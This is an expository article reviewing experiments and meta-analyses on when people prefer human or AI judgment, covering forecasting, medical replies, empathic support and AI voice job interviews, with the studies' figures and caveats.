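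## The case that it depends on the task, from forecasts to medical care

Buyers can judge a picture or a game for themselves, but people who rely on a forecast or a diagnosis often can't check it until much later, so they have to decide whose judgment to trust. In experiments on such choices, people prefer humans for some tasks and machines for others.

### Forecasts and visible mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey studied why people choose a human's forecast over a more accurate one from an algorithm. In the first of their five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They saw facts about real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how each had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model also predicted the rankings from the same facts.

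The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answer after each. Another saw the model's 15 forecasts and the right answers, a third made forecasts and also saw the model's, and the last had no practice round. Before making forecasts for ten more applicants, everyone chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all ten. The pay was $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

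The model's forecasts would have earned participants an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own. But people who had seen both sets of practice forecasts were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform. The gap was about 40 percentage points, inferred from the study's test statistic. Across all five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better.

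After people saw the model's errors, their confidence in it fell from about 3.1 to 2.6 on a five-point scale. Their own errors were larger on average, but seeing them lowered people's confidence in themselves by less than 0.1, a change that could be due to chance. People therefore seem to lose more trust in a machine than in a person after a similar mistake.

The aversion depended on seeing the model make mistakes, so these results don't show a general dislike of machines. They also don't show that people will pay more for human work. Participants who bet on their own forecasts earned about 40 cents less on average than they would have with the model, but they didn't know that, and many probably expected to earn more. Because they were choosing between the model and themselves, the choice also partly measured self-confidence. In the last study, participants chose between the model's forecasts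 and a stranger's. Seeing the model perform still made them less likely to bet on it, but they did so more often than people in the first study had.

### Taking an algorithm's advice

Researchers often cite Dietvorst and colleagues as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore tested that belief in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) by giving people identical advice under different labels and measuring how far each person moved toward it. Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, hears 163 and changes the answer to 153 has moved 50% of the way.

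In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received advice that was one pound off the truth. They moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people. The pattern was similar when participants predicted the chart positions of songs (37% and 21%) and how attractive one stranger would find another (38% and 26%). The researchers also asked 119 academics to predict the result of the attractiveness experiment, and the academics expected people to prefer human advice.

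Logg and colleagues also reused one of Dietvorst's forecasting tasks, without a practice round. When the alternative was another participant's forecast, 88% of people tied their bonus to the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own forecast. The two papers are therefore compatible. People often start out trusting an algorithm and lose that trust when they see it make mistakes.

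Neither result is strong evidence about professional services, because the human advisers in these experiments were mostly ordinary participants, and nobody would normally pay a random stranger for a forecast. The recipient's expertise also mattered. Logg and colleagues tested 70 national security professionals, who gave little weight to advice from any source. When algorithmic advice was available, their forecasts were less accurate than those of the general public.

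### Capability and personal treatment

Xin Qin and colleagues tried to explain why some studies find aversion to AI and others find appreciation. Their review, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), combines 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people favour AI when it seems more capable than a human and the task doesn't seem to need personal treatment. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when both conditions held, and preferred humans by 0.50 when either failed.

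According to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no — even when AI is right* (2025), people tend to prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales and identifying a painting's period. But for diagnosing skin cancer, patients often want a human doctor even when the AI is more accurate, because they think a doctor will understand their particular circumstances.

The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* breaks the results down further. The table gives the average preference for AI in standard deviations, after the researchers removed eight outliers. Negative numbers mean people preferred humans.

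| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | +0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

A need for personal treatment turns people against AI they consider capable, but it makes little difference when they already think the AI is worse. Results also vary widely around these averages. Even in the top-left cell, the researchers' 80% prediction interval for a new result runs from −0.14 to +0.67, so some tasks that meet both conditions could still produce a mild preference for humans. Coders rated how capable AI seemed and how personal each task was, and the participants may have seen the tasks differently.

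The review also found that the preference for AI was stronger in what people said than in what they did, the opposite of what one would expect if people only pretended to prefer humans. But *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), a review of 440 results from 76,142 people, found that aversion to AI was weaker in more realistic studies. The average aversion was 0.21 standard deviations, and it had almost vanished in the most recent research. The two reviews also differ on robots, which brought out more appreciation in one and the strongest aversion in the other.

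In Zehnle and colleagues' data, people preferred human experts to AI by 0.27 standard deviations, but had no preference for humans without expertise over AI. Only 52 of the 440 results came from incentivised experiments. Aversion to AI averaged 0.16 standard deviations in those and 0.22 in the rest, a difference that chance could explain. So the literature contains little evidence on whether money changes these preferences. Both reviews also rely mainly on studies from before ChatGPT, when participants often had to imagine what a capable AI would be like.

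Qin's two conditions may apply more to the net price gap than to the human premium. A patient who wants a doctor only because she expects the doctor to notice what is unusual about her case is paying for quality, and her preference should fade once an AI shows that it can do this just as well.

### Early resistance to medical AI

For *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge offered students a free assessment of their stress levels. 40% signed up when a doctor would make the diagnosis, compared with 26% when a computer would. The researchers had described both as equally accurate.

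In another of their experiments, participants considered a $50 stress test that a doctor or a machine could perform with the same accuracy. Those given the machine by default said they would pay more to switch to the doctor than those given the doctor would pay to switch to the machine. This comes close to a human premium, since the stated accuracy was equal, but the payments were hypothetical.

Longoni and colleagues traced the resistance to a worry that a machine would treat the patient as an average case. Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as unusual. It weakened when the AI's advice was presented as tailored to the patient, and disappeared when the AI only supported a doctor who made the decision. This suggests that accuracy figures didn't address people's doubts about the machine's quality. These experiments were run before most people had talked to a capable chatbot,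 so their numbers are a poor guide to what patients would do today.

### Blind comparisons of medical replies

In 2023, John Ayers and colleagues published *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions Posted to a Public Social Media Forum*. They randomly selected 195 exchanges from October 2022 in which a verified physician had answered a member of the public on Reddit's r/AskDocs. Volunteers answer medical questions on this forum, and moderators verify the credentials of those who say they are doctors. The researchers then put the same questions to ChatGPT to compare its replies with the physicians'.

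For each question, three licensed health professionals compared the two replies without knowing which one ChatGPT wrote. They preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations. They rated 78.5% of ChatGPT's replies as good or very good in quality, compared with 22.1% of the physicians'. They rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

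The study doesn't show that patients would rather have ChatGPT than their doctor. The raters were professionals, and worried patients may find different things comforting. The physicians were unpaid volunteers answering strangers without being able to examine them or see their medical records. Their replies averaged 52 words, while ChatGPT's averaged 211. Raters may have mistaken length for care, or used it to guess which reply came from the chatbot. Longer physician replies scored better, though still below ChatGPT's, but even these were mostly far shorter than a typical ChatGPT reply. Nobody paid for the replies, so the study compares ChatGPT with free advice from busy doctors rather than with the care patients pay for at a clinic.

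Alastair Howcroft and colleagues reviewed 15 later comparisons in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2025). In 13, the chatbot's replies scored significantly higher for empathy, and both exceptions concerned dermatology. The average advantage in the studies they could combine was 0.87 standard deviations, a large effect. But the raters were often not the patients, and they judged only written text, which may miss the reassurance a doctor gives in person.

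### The same words from a person or a machine

Label experiments with supportive replies have found a preference for human authors, as many of those with art and writing did.

Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak ran an experiment for *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024). Participants described a difficult situation in their lives and received a reply written by either a person or an AI. Separately, the researchers varied whether the reply was labeled as written by a person or an AI. Participants felt more heard when an AI had written the reply, but less heard when the reply was labeled as AI-written.

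*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Matan Rubin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar label effect in nine studies with 6,282 participants. All the replies came from AI, so only the label differed. People found the same kind of reply more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written it. The effect was largest for replies that expressed shared feeling and care. Even with a human label, people who suspected the writer had used AI felt less supported.

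Rubin and colleagues also let people choose between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a human. Many chose to wait for the human, even for days or weeks. Because they gave up time, this is stronger evidence of a human premium than a rating. But participants chose before reading either reply, so some may have waited because they expected the human's to be better. The choice also doesn't measure how much money they would have paid.

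People who prefer human authors may still be more satisfied with AI's work if it is better. For a 2025 paper, Joanna Cavalier and colleagues surveyed members of a patient advisory group at Duke University's health system about replies to medical messages. Respondents were more satisfied with replies drafted by AI than with those drafted by clinicians, by 0.30 points on a five-point scale. Learning that AI had written a reply lowered their satisfaction, but by less than 0.30 points. This is probably because most of the messages were practical ones about symptoms, medicines and test results, where a clear answer may matter more to a patient than the feeling that someone cares.

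### Choosing an interviewer for a real job

Most of these experiments asked people to imagine a service or used small stakes. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied people applying for real jobs. A recruitment firm in the Philippines received 70,884 applications for customer service positions and randomly divided the 67,056 eligible ones into three groups. Human recruiters interviewed applicants in one group, an AI voice agent interviewed those in another, and those in the third could choose either. At the start of each interview, the agent said it was an AI.

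Among applicants who made a choice, 78% picked the AI interviewer. The share was 82% among those applying remotely and 69% among those who came to the firm's offices. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) notes that earlier studies of automated interviews had raised concerns about fairness, control and the lack of social presence. In this study, only about 5% of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to a machine.

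The AI interviews also led to better results. Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% received a job offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. The two groups were about equally willing to recommend the firm to a friend. Applicants found the AI interviews less natural, but fewer reported gender discrimination with the AI (3.3%) than with a human (6.0%). The 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms* adds that the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position at the firm after the experiment ended.

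The 78% of applicants who chose the AI when neither interviewer cost them anything may still have placed some value on a human interviewer. The AI could call at any hour, including right after the invitation arrived, while a recruiter had to find a free slot. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* lists convenience among the likely reasons for the choice, along with a more standardised interview and a belief that the AI would be fairer. Some applicants might have preferred a person at the same hour but chosen the AI to avoid the wait. The procedure may also have raised the AI's share, because applicants who didn't choose in time got a call from the AI, which explained how it worked and then asked them to decide.

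Some applicants may also have chosen whichever interviewer they thought would make them look better. Those who picked the AI scored lower on the firm's tests, averaging 3.14 out of 6 for language, compared with 3.37 for those who picked a human. In a follow-up described in Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi modelled what happens if employers treat the choice as information about an applicant. In their model, weaker applicants end up worse off than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random.

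Every applicant also knew that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the hiring decision, so they gave up only the human interviewer. Longoni's participants similarly accepted medical AI when a doctor had the final say.
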